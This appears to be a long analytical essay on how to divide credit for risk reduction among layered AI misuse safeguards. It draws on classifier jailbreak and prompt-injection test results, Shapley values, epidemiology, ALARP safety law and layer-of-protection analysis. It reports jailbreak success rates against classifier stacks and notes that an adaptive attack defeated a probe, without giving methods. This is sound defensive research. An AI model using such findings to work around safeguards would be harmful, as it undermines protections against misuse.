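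If another layer cuts the chance of success at each step from 60% to 50%, the chance of completing a one-step process falls by 17%. For a process with ten independent steps, it falls by 84%. If one method of attack works on either every step or none, the reduction is 17% however many steps there are. The same test result could support any of these figures. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, partly because a long process requires reliable answers.

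Even test failures can be too rare to compare. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found no leaks in 5,000 attacks on a full set of defences, and 23 in 5,000 after removing the output filter. The filter's leave-one-out credit is therefore 0.46 percentage points, but the data are consistent with it cutting leaks by any factor from about 6 upward. The output filter also stopped every leak by itself, so the other defences together have a measured leave-one-out credit of zero.

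### What the developers have tested

Anthropic's published tests mostly compare versions of its classifiers. Its May 2025 report on deployment safeguards lists six kinds of safeguard, but the tests it describes cover earlier and pre-release classifiers and the response to new jailbreaks. In 2026 Anthropic compared automated red-teaming with its bug bounties on three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, according to its October roadmap. That comparison mainly helps to judge the testing method.

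*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four complete classifier systems. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the newest. The newest system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest's, but if the two were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the newest would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between tests.

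The successor to the oldest system also replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one classifier that reads the output together with the input. The output classifier's credit in the old system therefore has no counterpart in the new one.

OpenAI ran jailbreak tests on Astra without the production classifiers, and SecureBio ran its tests with safeguards on. The two sets of tests used different requests, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the classifiers' contribution.

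None of these results gives each layer's share of the risk reduction. Sharma and colleagues come closest. They measured attack success rates as layers were added in one order, starting with a model that had no training to refuse harmful requests, then using one with that training, and then adding the input and output classifiers. The last column applies the method used for the chatbot study, assuming only that adding a layer never raises risk.

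| Layer added | Attack success afterwards | Points removed | Reduction factor | Possible Shapley value, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | about 16% | – | – | – |
| Safety training | about 14% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 10.8 |
| Input classifier | 2% | 12 | 7 | 2.0 to 13.8 |
| Output classifier | 0.5% | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 to 10.5 |

In this order, the output classifier gets about 10% of the credit in points but 40% on a logarithmic scale. Its Shapley value could be anything from 3% to 68% of the total, because Sharma and colleagues report results for only four of the eight configurations. They don't report results for the output classifier without the input classifier, or for either classifier without safety training.

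The 16% starting point is also much lower than one would expect for a model with no safety training. The prompts came from people who were trying to get past a model with classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues think the testers often changed the meaning of the question to do so. The answers then contained less of the harmful information that the graders were looking for. Someone facing the unprotected model could have asked the original question. These results therefore show how each configuration handles attacks designed for the full stack.

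In a separate test on chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the attack success rate on that model was close to 100% by design. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a safety-trained model and less than 5% of the time once it also had both classifiers. The classifiers therefore removed more than 81 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the first test. The proportional cuts were much closer, at least 94% in this test and 96% in the first. But the two classifiers were always on together in this test, so it provides no evidence about how to divide the credit between them.

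## Whether jointly produced safety has shares at all

Even if a developer could measure the risk removed by every configuration, against attackers whose behaviour was fully specified, some biologists, epidemiologists and philosophers would doubt that each layer had a share of the total. They think that when causes work together, there may be no fact about how much of the result came from each.

### Causes that work together

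In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper on genetics, Lewontin (2006) considers two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick to measure who did more would be absurd. Lewontin concludes that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event unless those causes are entirely independent.

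The area of a field is a common illustration of the same point. A field 20 metres long and 10 metres wide has an area of 200 square metres, but it makes no sense to ask how many of them come from the length. If either dimension were zero, there would be no area, so length and width are like the prerequisite pair.

Some joint effects can be divided among their causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, notes that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Separate laws give the two forces, and the forces add. The effects of a biology classifier and a cybersecurity classifier also add if the two stop entirely different attacks. Credit can't be divided this way between detecting abusers and being able to ban them, because neither has an effect without the other.

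Geneticists tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the *variation* in height within a population comes from genes and how much from environment. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on which genes and environments the population happens to contain. Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation. He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcomes for each combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for safeguards is the table of v(S) for every configuration.

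### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists often let shares overlap. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed treating each case of a disease as the result of several component causes that are sufficient only together. If any one had been missing, the case would not have occurred in that way, so each gets full credit for it.

Suppose that of 100 cases of lung cancer, 40 required both smoking and asbestos, 30 required smoking but not asbestos, 10 required asbestos but not smoking, and 20 required neither. Without smoking there would be 70 fewer cases, and without asbestos 50 fewer, so the attributable fractions are 70% and 50%. They add up to 120% because the 40 joint cases count towards both, since removing either exposure would have prevented them.

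Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, criticises researchers who force such figures to add up to 100%. One of her examples is phenylketonuria, which causes intellectual disability only in people who have both an inherited metabolic defect and phenylalanine in their diet. The disability is therefore 100% genetic and 100% environmental. Either correcting the defect or changing the diet would prevent all of it, so doing both would prevent no more than doing one.

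Krieger also describes a famous table of the causes of cancer deaths that Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Its best estimates add up to 97%, although Doll and Peto knew that the causes could overlap. A 1985 version has almost the same estimates but gives the total as "200 or more", with a note that the listed figures came to about 100 by coincidence.

Her claim that the fractions must exceed 100% when a disease has several causes is too strong. If everyone had two exposures and either was enough to cause the disease, removing just one would prevent nothing, so both fractions would be zero. The first-in credits of the prerequisite pair are zero for the same reason. The sum can be below, equal to or above 100%, depending on how the causes combine.

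People who expect shares to total 100% can misread a single correct figure. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some have concluded from attributable fractions of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors that the other 75% of the disease has no known cause. This does not follow, because a known and an unknown cause can both be necessary for the same case. Similarly, with the independent barriers, the classifier alone removes 90 of 100 units, but the access controls alone remove 80, not just the remaining 10.

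One of Krieger's examples shows the difference between explaining variation and explaining causes. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found a correlation of 0.81 between a tissue's lifetime cancer risk and the number of times its stem cells divide. They squared this to get 65% and concluded that only a third of the variation in risk among tissues comes from environment or inheritance. Two critics, Weinberg and Zaykin, imagined a carcinogen that doubled the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would then be due to the carcinogen, but the correlation, which Tomasetti and Vogelstein calculated on a logarithmic scale, would not change.

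*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to combinations of causes, so its figures add up to exactly 100%. In the lung cancer example, smoking without asbestos would get 30%, asbestos without smoking 10%, the two together 40%, and everything else 20%. This describes how the cases arose without dividing the joint 40% between smoking and asbestos.

### A sum that fails without any overlap

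Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, give an example in which the attributable fractions for two exposures don't add up to the joint fraction, even though nobody has both exposures. One exposure affects 20% of the population and doubles the risk of disease, and the other affects another 30% and triples it. A standard formula gives separate fractions of 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.167 and 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375, which add up to 0.542. The joint fraction is only 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.444 (they print 0.445).

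The gap comes from the formula and is not a general result. If it were, even layers that stop entirely different attacks would have no consistent shares. Counting the cases shows where the gap comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the risk without either exposure is 1%.

| Group | People | Cases now | Cases if nobody had either exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First exposure | 200 | 4 | 2 |
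| Second exposure | 300 | 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 18 | 10 |

Removing the first exposure prevents 2 of the 18 cases, or 0.111, and removing the second prevents 6, or 0.333. These add up to exactly 0.444. The formula's 0.167 is 2 divided by 12, the number of cases there would be if nobody had the second exposure. Its 0.375 is 6 divided by 16, the number there would be if nobody had the first.

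The two fractions therefore have different denominators. The formula assumes that people without one exposure have the baseline risk, but here many of them have the other exposure. Erren and Morfeld warn earlier in the same paper that the formula is guaranteed to be valid only when other factors don't distort the comparison. Their example is a good reason to check the baseline, but it doesn't show that separate causes lack shares. v(S) avoids this error because it always starts from the risk with no layers.

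### Responsibility without a fixed total

In 1985, Michael Zimmerman argued against the idea that responsibility comes in a fixed amount, with each person's portion shrinking as more people become involved. Talk of sharing responsibility can suggest this idea, which some philosophers call the pie fallacy. In a typical example, an assassin fires a deadly shot and is fully responsible for the victim's death. If a second assassin fires an equally deadly shot at the same moment, the first has still done the same thing, and it is hard to see why his responsibility should be halved.

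The answer is less clear if the victim could have survived one bullet but not two. Zimmerman thought each assassin would still be fully responsible. Others who reject a fixed total of responsibility think each is less responsible, because his shot only partly caused the death. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) also bases partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. So one can reject a fixed total and still hold that responsibility comes in degrees.

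The two shots that are each deadly alone are like the duplicates, and the two that kill only together are like the prerequisite pair. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the death equally in both cases. Someone who held each assassin fully responsible in the first case and partly responsible in the second would reject that equal split for the duplicates.

### Parfit's rescuers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit attacked what he called the share-of-the-total view. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* illustrates the view with an example in which ten people together save ten lives and each person gets credit for one. Parfit objected that people who try to maximise their own share can make bad choices.

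In his first example, a hundred trapped miners will survive if four people stand on a platform. A rescuer can join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone, in which case a fifth person will take the empty place. Joining gives the rescuer a quarter of the credit for a hundred lives, or 25 lives, which is more than the ten saved alone. But if the rescuer goes elsewhere, 110 people survive instead of 100.

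In the second example there is no fifth person, and the rescuer could save 50 people elsewhere. The share-of-the-total view implies that the rescuer should leave, because 50 is more than a share of 25, but leaving saves 50 people instead of 100.

Sempere (2020) argues in *Shapley Values II* that the Shapley value gives the right answer in both cases because it accounts for what the rescuer could do without the others. The table uses the values Sempere assigns to each group of rescuers.

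| Rescuer's choice | Lives saved in total | Equal share | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First example: join | 100 | 25 | 26 |
| First example: go elsewhere | 110 | 10 | 28 |
| Second example: join | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Second example: go elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The better choice gives the rescuer a higher Shapley value each time, but the increase understates how much better the choice is. In the first example, going elsewhere saves ten more lives but raises the rescuer's value by only 2, because the choice changes only the total for the full group and the Shapley value splits that change equally among all five people. A rescuer weighing the extra lives against some personal danger would need to count all ten.

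### Shapley values against counterfactual impact

The same disagreement arose among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. They often apply leave-one-out credit to donors by measuring counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the donor minus its value without the donor. Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that donors should use the Shapley value instead.

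In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good and needs both donations, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If they choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, although the total is also 15. With separate projects, each has an impact of 10 and the total is 20. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact could therefore both settle on the joint project and lose 5 units. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, which favours the better outcome.

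The philosopher Toby Ord made the best reply, in a comment that Sempere quotes in part. Suppose the first donor has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project. The second can now complete it and add 15 units of good, or fund a separate project and add 10. If the second donor compares 7.5, half the credit for the joint project, with 10, they will choose the separate project and do 5 units less good. Ord suggested treating decisions others have already made as part of the environment, and applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still open.

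Sempere replies that this rewards people for committing early. A donor with a favourite charity could pay part of a project's cost and rely on others to complete it, even if those others would have preferred to spend their money elsewhere. Counterfactual reasoning can also affect cooperation in practice. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell, which recommends charities, of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million in total, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8 million. If GiveWell counted the planned gift towards its target, SCI would end up with about $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have received about $7 million, so donors in that position have a reason to hide their plans.

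*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a broader case for the Shapley value. Counterfactual reasoning helps donors consider what would happen if they did nothing, but a donor who pays for bed nets may then take all the credit for lives that others helped save. The Shapley value gives credit to everyone involved.

Ord is right about a donation that nobody can take back. But once the first donor has paid, only the second still has a decision to make, and with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. The conflict arises from still using the two-donor values at that point. Sempere makes a similar adjustment for another of Parfit's examples, in which five people stand on a platform that needs four. If all five arrive together, each gets a fifth of the credit, but if one joins after seeing four already there, that person gets none.

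They still disagree about which decisions are open. Donors who deal with each other every year may change next year's plans in response to this year's choices, and Sempere thinks some decisions already made can count as open. Safeguard layers don't bargain, so this part of the dispute applies only to the people who pay for them, such as two companies whose identity checks reduce total risk only if both adopt them.

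### Credit as a convention

Someone can accept that a layer has no true causal share and still want to divide the credit. A bonus fund or a shared bill has a fixed total that somebody has to split. Compensation payments also have to add up to the victim's loss, even if responsibility has no fixed total. The Shapley axioms can then describe a fair division without anyone having to believe that the classifier really removed 54 of the 98 units.

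*Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* takes a similar view of County Health Rankings, which scores the health of American counties with weights of 40% for social and economic factors, 30% for health behaviours, 20% for clinical care and 10% for the physical environment. The article accepts these weights for ranking counties, provided users say openly that they are value judgements. It does not accept them as a description of what causes ill health or as a basis for policy.

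A convention still needs a reason behind it, and the Shapley axioms leave out some things that people consider fair. Sempere gives the example of a charitable project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who pays for everything and does all the work. In another version, Pamela hears about it and calls Anna, and they split the money and the work equally. The Shapley value gives Peter and Pamela the same credit, because in each version the project needed both people. Since it is the only rule that meets its four axioms, no rule can meet them all and also give Pamela more. Likewise, the table of v(S) for a set of safeguards doesn't record how much work went into each layer, so a rule based only on that table can't reward a team for its effort.

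Shares that add up to a total can make causes look more separate than they are. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each loss of health to a single cause. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this creates the illusion that the causes are independent. If they were independent, removing one would reduce the total loss by exactly the amount assigned to it. Security logs that credit each blocked request to the layer that blocked it can create the same illusion.

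The people who draw up such divisions also disagree with one another. *The bio-psycho-social determinants of health*, an account of a Canadian research programme, reports that published pie charts of what determines health are "in profound disagreement". Many of the charts don't even specify whether they divide all deaths, early deaths or years of healthy life lost.

### Contributions that stay fixed

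Some contributions don't depend on the other causes, as long as we measure the contributions as multipliers. For example, doubling a field's length doubles its area whatever its width. Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, shows that the same reasoning works for disease when the effects of risk factors multiply.

Suppose smoking multiplies everyone's risk by *k*, and let T be the number of cases there would be if nobody smoked, given everybody's other risk factors. If everyone smoked, there would be *k*T cases. The share that smoking causes is then

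(*k*T − T) ÷ *k*T = 1 − 1/*k*.

T cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on the other risk factors. If *k* is 2, the share is a half. Similarly, a classifier that divides risk by 10 and works independently of the other layers always removes 90% of the risk that would otherwise remain.

Webster estimated how much smoking and body mass index contribute to 226 diseases, using data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Reading those estimates as causal requires the right diagram of which factors affect which, and Webster says this isn't possible for every risk factor.

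This is more a use of the exception Lewontin allowed for independent causes than a refutation of him. Fixed contributions are also not the same as shares of a total. The independent barriers remove 90% and 80% of whatever risk reaches them, and those percentages add up to 170%. Taking logarithms produces shares that add up, but they are not shares of the harm prevented. Duplicates and the prerequisite pair don't have fixed factors.

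Even for those pairs, a question about a specific change, such as how much risk would return if the developer removed one layer, has a definite answer. Lewontin's argument gives no reason to doubt that answer, since it comes from the kind of table he recommended.

### Three claims about shares

The arguments against shares support different conclusions, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

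The most radical claim is that no division exists. The examples of Lewontin's mortar and the area of the field support this when causes interact. The claim is convincing for detection and bans, but wrong for two classifiers that stop entirely different attacks. It is also wrong arithmetically, because any total can be divided by some rule. Rothman's component causes and the example of the assassins support the weaker claim that each cause's contribution can be definite even if the contributions don't add up to the total.

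A second claim is that *many divisions exist and none is privileged*. The best evidence is that the table of v(S) doesn't determine how to divide credit for the overlap. Either of the independent barriers would have stopped the same 72 units, and giving the classifier credit for all of them is as consistent with the measurements as splitting the credit equally. The conflicting pie charts show that researchers make such choices in practice, though some of the charts differ only because they divide different outcomes.

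The third claim is that *one division is privileged for a given purpose*. The fairness axioms support this for dividing a fixed sum among people who accept those axioms. Parfit and Ord support a slightly different claim, that when everyone else's actions are settled, the right *figure* for a person choosing what to do is the difference their choice makes. That figure needn't be part of any division.

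All three can be true of the same stack if the first is about causes. There may be no causal fact about which barrier stopped the 72 units, and there may be many ways to split them, but an equal split could still be the fairest basis for paying two teams. Agreeing on that split for the payments would not justify reporting the classifier's 54 units as the amount of harm it prevented.

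## Which figure suits which decision

A split of the credit that two teams accept as a fair basis for their bonuses can still be a bad guide to which of their layers to keep. In the examples below, each layer in the standard cases costs 30 a year, and preventing one unit of risk is worth 1.

A developer deciding whether to drop one layer needs to know its leave-one-out credit, which is the risk that would return without it. Each of the duplicate classifiers has a Shapley value of 45 and costs 30, so a developer who went by Shapley values would keep both, even though dropping one of them would bring back no risk.

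The right figure for deciding whether to add a layer is its incremental credit after the layers already in place. A vendor that tests its classifier on an unprotected model will report first-in credit, which is 90 for each duplicate. A developer who already has one duplicate and buys the other because of that figure pays 30 and removes no further risk. With the prerequisite pair, first-in credit can lead to the opposite mistake. The power to ban removes no risk by itself, so a developer who can already detect abuse might turn it down, even though adding it would remove 90 units.

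Choosing between whole stacks, or claiming that a system is safe enough, requires v(S) for each complete stack. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model only if the residual risk is 5 units or less. Each duplicate cuts the risk by a factor of 10 when tested alone, and multiplying the two factors predicts a residual risk of 1 unit. The company would release the model, but the actual residual risk would be 10 units, twice its limit. A safety claim also depends on the starting risk, since a stack that removes 98 units leaves 2 if the starting risk is 100 but 22 if it is 120.

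The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed sum among people who accept its axioms. If a manager used leave-one-out credit to divide a bonus fund, the two teams that built the duplicates would get nothing, although their classifiers together remove 90 units. The Shapley value can also divide a bill if the table lists costs instead of risk. Suppose a chatbot needs a classifier that costs 30, an AI agent needs a better one that costs 50, and the better one can serve both. If we average each product's added cost over the two orders in which they could be added, the chatbot pays 15 and the agent 35. If each product paid only what the company would save by withdrawing it, the chatbot would pay nothing and the agent 20, leaving 30 of the bill unpaid.

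### Reasonable practicability

Whether a layer is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as how much risk it removes. British safety law has a test for this that deliberately favours safety. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

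*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A company must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than those benefits are worth. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five employees from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

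HSE has no formula for what counts as "gross". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, repeats figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs could be up to 3 times the benefits before the disproportion became gross. For risks to the public, the factor was about 2 for low risks and about 10 for higher ones.

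UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the values HSE then put on deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

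A calculation like this is never enough on its own. ONR expects inspectors to rely mainly on reasoned argument and established good practice, and doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. HSE expects companies to compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it when a technology is too new to have established good practice, as is often the case with AI safeguards.

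### How the order of adoption changes the result

Suppose a company applies the numerical part of the test to the independent barriers and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than 3 times the benefit. Each layer costs 30, as before.

| Order considered | Cost ÷ benefit, first layer | Cost ÷ benefit, second layer | Layers installed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Classifier, then access controls | 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33 | 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 | Classifier | 10 |
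| Access controls, then classifier | 30 ÷ 80 = 0.38 | 30 ÷ 18 = 1.67 | Both | 2 |

If the company considers the classifier first, access controls then fail the test, and the company installs only the classifier. If it considers access controls first, the classifier also passes, and the company installs both. The costs, the threat and the layers are the same in both cases, but considering the classifier first leaves five times as much risk.

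Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) calls this problem option dependence. A measure may be reasonably practicable by itself but not once the company has installed a cheaper one. The guidance also suggests considering how certain each measure's effect is, and generally ranks preventing a hazard above limiting its consequences. These are sensible ways to choose between measures, but they don't establish which calculation is right.

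The order can also have lasting effects. Suppose the company has installed both layers and the access controls later break down. Restoring them would cost 30 and remove 8 units, so by the numerical test alone the company could leave them broken. Oil & Gas UK calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it, because once a company has installed a measure, restoring it is good practice. One company might therefore never have to install access controls, while another with the same risks and costs has to keep repairing them. However, HSE lets companies relax a standard they voluntarily set above the legal requirement, so the second company might avoid the repairs if the regulator accepted the classifier alone as sufficient.

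### Testing packages

The order stops mattering if the company compares complete packages, each measured against having no layers. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note that HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors to evaluate options and combinations of options this way. The last column of the table shows each package's value when a unit of risk removed counts for 3, the limit of gross disproportion.

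| Package | Cost | Risk removed | Cost ÷ benefit | 3 × risk removed − cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Classifier | 30 | 90 | 0.33 | 240 |
| Access controls | 30 | 80 | 0.38 | 210 |
| Both | 60 | 98 | 0.61 | 234 |

ONR says a company should choose the safest option or combination that is reasonably practicable. Together, the two layers cost 0.61 times their benefit, so by this rule the company installs both, whichever it considered first.

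The company has to evaluate the prerequisite pair as a package. Detection and the power to ban each cost 30 and remove nothing alone, so a company that tested them one at a time would reject both. Together they cost 60 and remove 90 units, or 0.67 per unit.

But a package can pass the test even if one of its measures adds too little to justify its cost. A package of two duplicate classifiers also costs 60 and removes 90 units, so it passes with the same ratio of 0.67 even though the second classifier removes no additional risk. The package of independent barriers has a ratio of 0.61, even though adding access controls to the classifier costs 3.75 times what it gains. HSE warns against this "belt and braces" approach of asking for more and more barriers, and says that inspectors can require a barrier only if its own cost isn't grossly disproportionate.

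Comparing packages with one another as well as with no layers avoids this. The classifier costs the same as access controls and removes 10 more units, so a company choosing a single layer should never choose access controls. Once the classifier is in place, access controls fail at 3.75. The last column of the table gives the same answer in one step, because the classifier alone has the highest value. For the duplicates, installing just one gives the highest value, and for the prerequisite pair, installing both does.

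The safest package that passes therefore has two layers, while the package with the highest value has one. The second rule is better at exposing measures that add little, but in this example it depends on very precise estimates. If the risk with no layers were 125 units instead of 100, access controls would remove 10 units after the classifier, and the ratio would be exactly 3, which no longer exceeds the limit. UKOPA's checklist notes that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not compelling evidence against a measure. By that standard, the ratio would have to be above 9 before the company could confidently reject access controls. Since estimates of AI misuse risk are probably at least that uncertain, a cautious company would install both layers.

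The British rules also leave out some of the costs of AI safeguards, because the checklist counts only costs to the company. OpenAI could include business it loses when Astra's safeguards refuse legitimate security work, but not the time that defenders lose. If the refusals left other people's systems exposed for longer, then under HSE's withdrawn note OpenAI would have subtracted the added risk it could control from the benefits.

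The test may soon change. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton (2025) recommended asking whether a measure is proportionate to the level of risk, instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon links this to a judge's remark that the present test is "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. The UK Government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle and has committed to carrying them out by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Only 10 had progressed significantly by the end of September 2026, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

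A stricter limit on costs would not solve the problem of order. If "proportionate" meant that costs could not exceed benefits, the second layer would fail in either order, because its costs would be 3.75 or 1.67 times its benefits. The company would end up with only the layer it considered first, so the residual risk would be 10 or 20 units, depending on the order.

### Layer of protection analysis

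Engineers in the chemical and fuel industries often use layer of protection analysis, which gives each layer a fixed factor, the probability that it fails when needed. They start with how often an event that could lead to an accident occurs, such as a gauge breaking on a tank. They multiply this frequency by each layer's factor and by the probabilities of other conditions for harm, such as a spark igniting the fuel or somebody being nearby. They add up the results for all the starting events and compare the total with a target.

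Multiplying gives the same result whatever the order of the layers, so this method avoids the problem in the last example. But it works only if the layers fail independently of one another and of whatever started the accident.

After a fuel tank overflowed and caused a huge explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent HSE their analyses of the risk of overfilling. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 of these analyses, seven in detail, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Many failed to show that their layers were independent. Often the same level sensor or control computer seemed to be part of more than one layer. In 11 of the 15 analyses, the two main layers were alarms that each needed an operator to respond.

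Some analyses counted the same thing twice. A typical study assumed that the tank gauge fails about once in ten years and that the gauge's high-level alarm fails one time in ten. If the alarm relies on that gauge, it fails whenever the gauge does, so a broken gauge will go unnoticed about once in ten years. Multiplying the two figures would wrongly give about once in a hundred years.

Analysts also counted low staffing more than once. They used it to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank, and again to lower the estimated chance that an explosion would kill somebody. It also affected their estimates of whether anyone would notice the overflow, although having fewer people on site should make noticing it less likely.

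One company divided its estimated risk by 5 for staff training and by 2 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues thought neither reduction belonged in the analysis, and removing both would make the estimate ten times higher. The company's three protective layers also seemed to share too many components to be effective. However, they thought the company's figure for gauge failures was overly cautious, which would make the site look less safe.

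Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied a single input. Even so, 11 recommended a more reliable system to prevent overfilling, so flawed analyses didn't necessarily lead to reckless decisions. The sample was small and covered one type of site, but it's easy to imagine the same mistakes with layered AI safeguards. For example, an offline monitor that examines only conversations a classifier has flagged can't count as a backup for what the classifier misses.

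The method also has a rule that AI developers could copy. Under the engineering standard for these systems, a company can't claim that a protective layer fails less than one time in ten unless it built the layer to the standard, even if a detailed analysis gives a lower figure. Several of the studies broke this rule. An AI developer could cap the credit for any layer at a factor of 10 until attackers who know about the layer have tried to defeat it. This would limit how much the developer overstates the risk reduction when a layer stops one kind of attack but not another, as the guard model did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests.

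### Ranking components in nuclear plants

US rules let a nuclear plant relax some special requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. Engineers judge how much equipment matters partly from importance measures such as risk achievement worth. The operator must also show that any increase in risk from all the changes together is small.

That second step matters because several small changes can combine into a large one. Suppose three independent layers each let through a tenth of the risk, so that 0.1 of the original 100 units remains. If a developer saves money by maintaining one layer less carefully and its miss rate triples, the residual risk rises to 0.3 units. Three reviews that each considered one such change alone would each find an increase of 0.2 units, or 0.6 in total. If the developer makes the same saving on all three layers, the residual risk rises by 2.6 units, to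 2.7.

Importance measures also assume that losing a component never makes the system safer. Engineers define the measures mainly for systems with this property, which they call coherent (Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues, 2019, *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*). The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the simulated nuclear plant suggest that AI safeguards may lack this property, though those results could be due to chance. A developer should check whether removing any layer makes the system safer before using a ranking to decide which layers matter.

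### What to report about a stack

None of the developers' published tests gives each layer's share of the risk reduction, and a single share would be of little use for most of these decisions anyway. A report on an AI stack should contain enough information for readers to work out the figure they need:

- *The configurations tested.* For each one, the report should give the result and the number of attempts. If testing every configuration is too expensive, a developer with seven layers could test the full stack, the seven versions with one layer missing and the 21 with two missing. That is 29 configurations instead of 128, and it would reveal any pair that the developer can't safely remove together.
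- *The attacker.* Readers need to know what the attacker knew, how many attempts it made and whether it adapted to the whole stack. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes gave harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attack that adapted to it.
- *The outcome.* The report should define a successful attack and say what happened to harmless requests in the same configurations.
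- *The scale.* Credits in percentage points and in factors can rank layers differently, so the report should give both, along with the success rate with no layers.
- *The meaning of "off".* The developer should say what happens to traffic that would have gone to the missing layer. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's sample of 19 defences, even the one whose developers tested every subset of layers explained this only partly.
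- *The range across orders.* A layer's lowest and highest incremental credits show how far its contribution depends on the rest of the stack.

For the three-layer chatbot defence that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the ranges would look like this.

| Layer | Percentage points removed | Reduction factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| L1, which screens the user's message | 11.1 to 27.2 | 1.45 to 1.98 |
| L2, which protects the operator's instructions | 12.7 to 19.6 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
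| L3, which audits the reply | 17.5 to 32.8 | 1.66 to 2.79 |

The ranges overlap on both scales, so the table doesn't encourage readers to treat the Shapley ranking of L1 and L2 as a fact about the layers. The ranges don't include sampling error, which the report should give separately. The report should also show where in the order each extreme occurs, because the range alone can't distinguish duplicates from the prerequisite pair, which both range from 0 to 90 units.

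As adopted, two of the main sets of rules for AI developers also don't require a figure for each layer's share of the risk reduction. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and review whether their safeguards are adequate. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing their safeguards and justifying why they accept the remaining risk.

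Requiring companies to report each layer's percentage of the credit would probably be a mistake. A company could raise the percentage for a favoured layer by counting it first or by splitting it in two, without making anyone safer. A regulator would learn more by asking for the test results for each configuration, including those with two layers removed, and could then calculate whichever credit its decision required.
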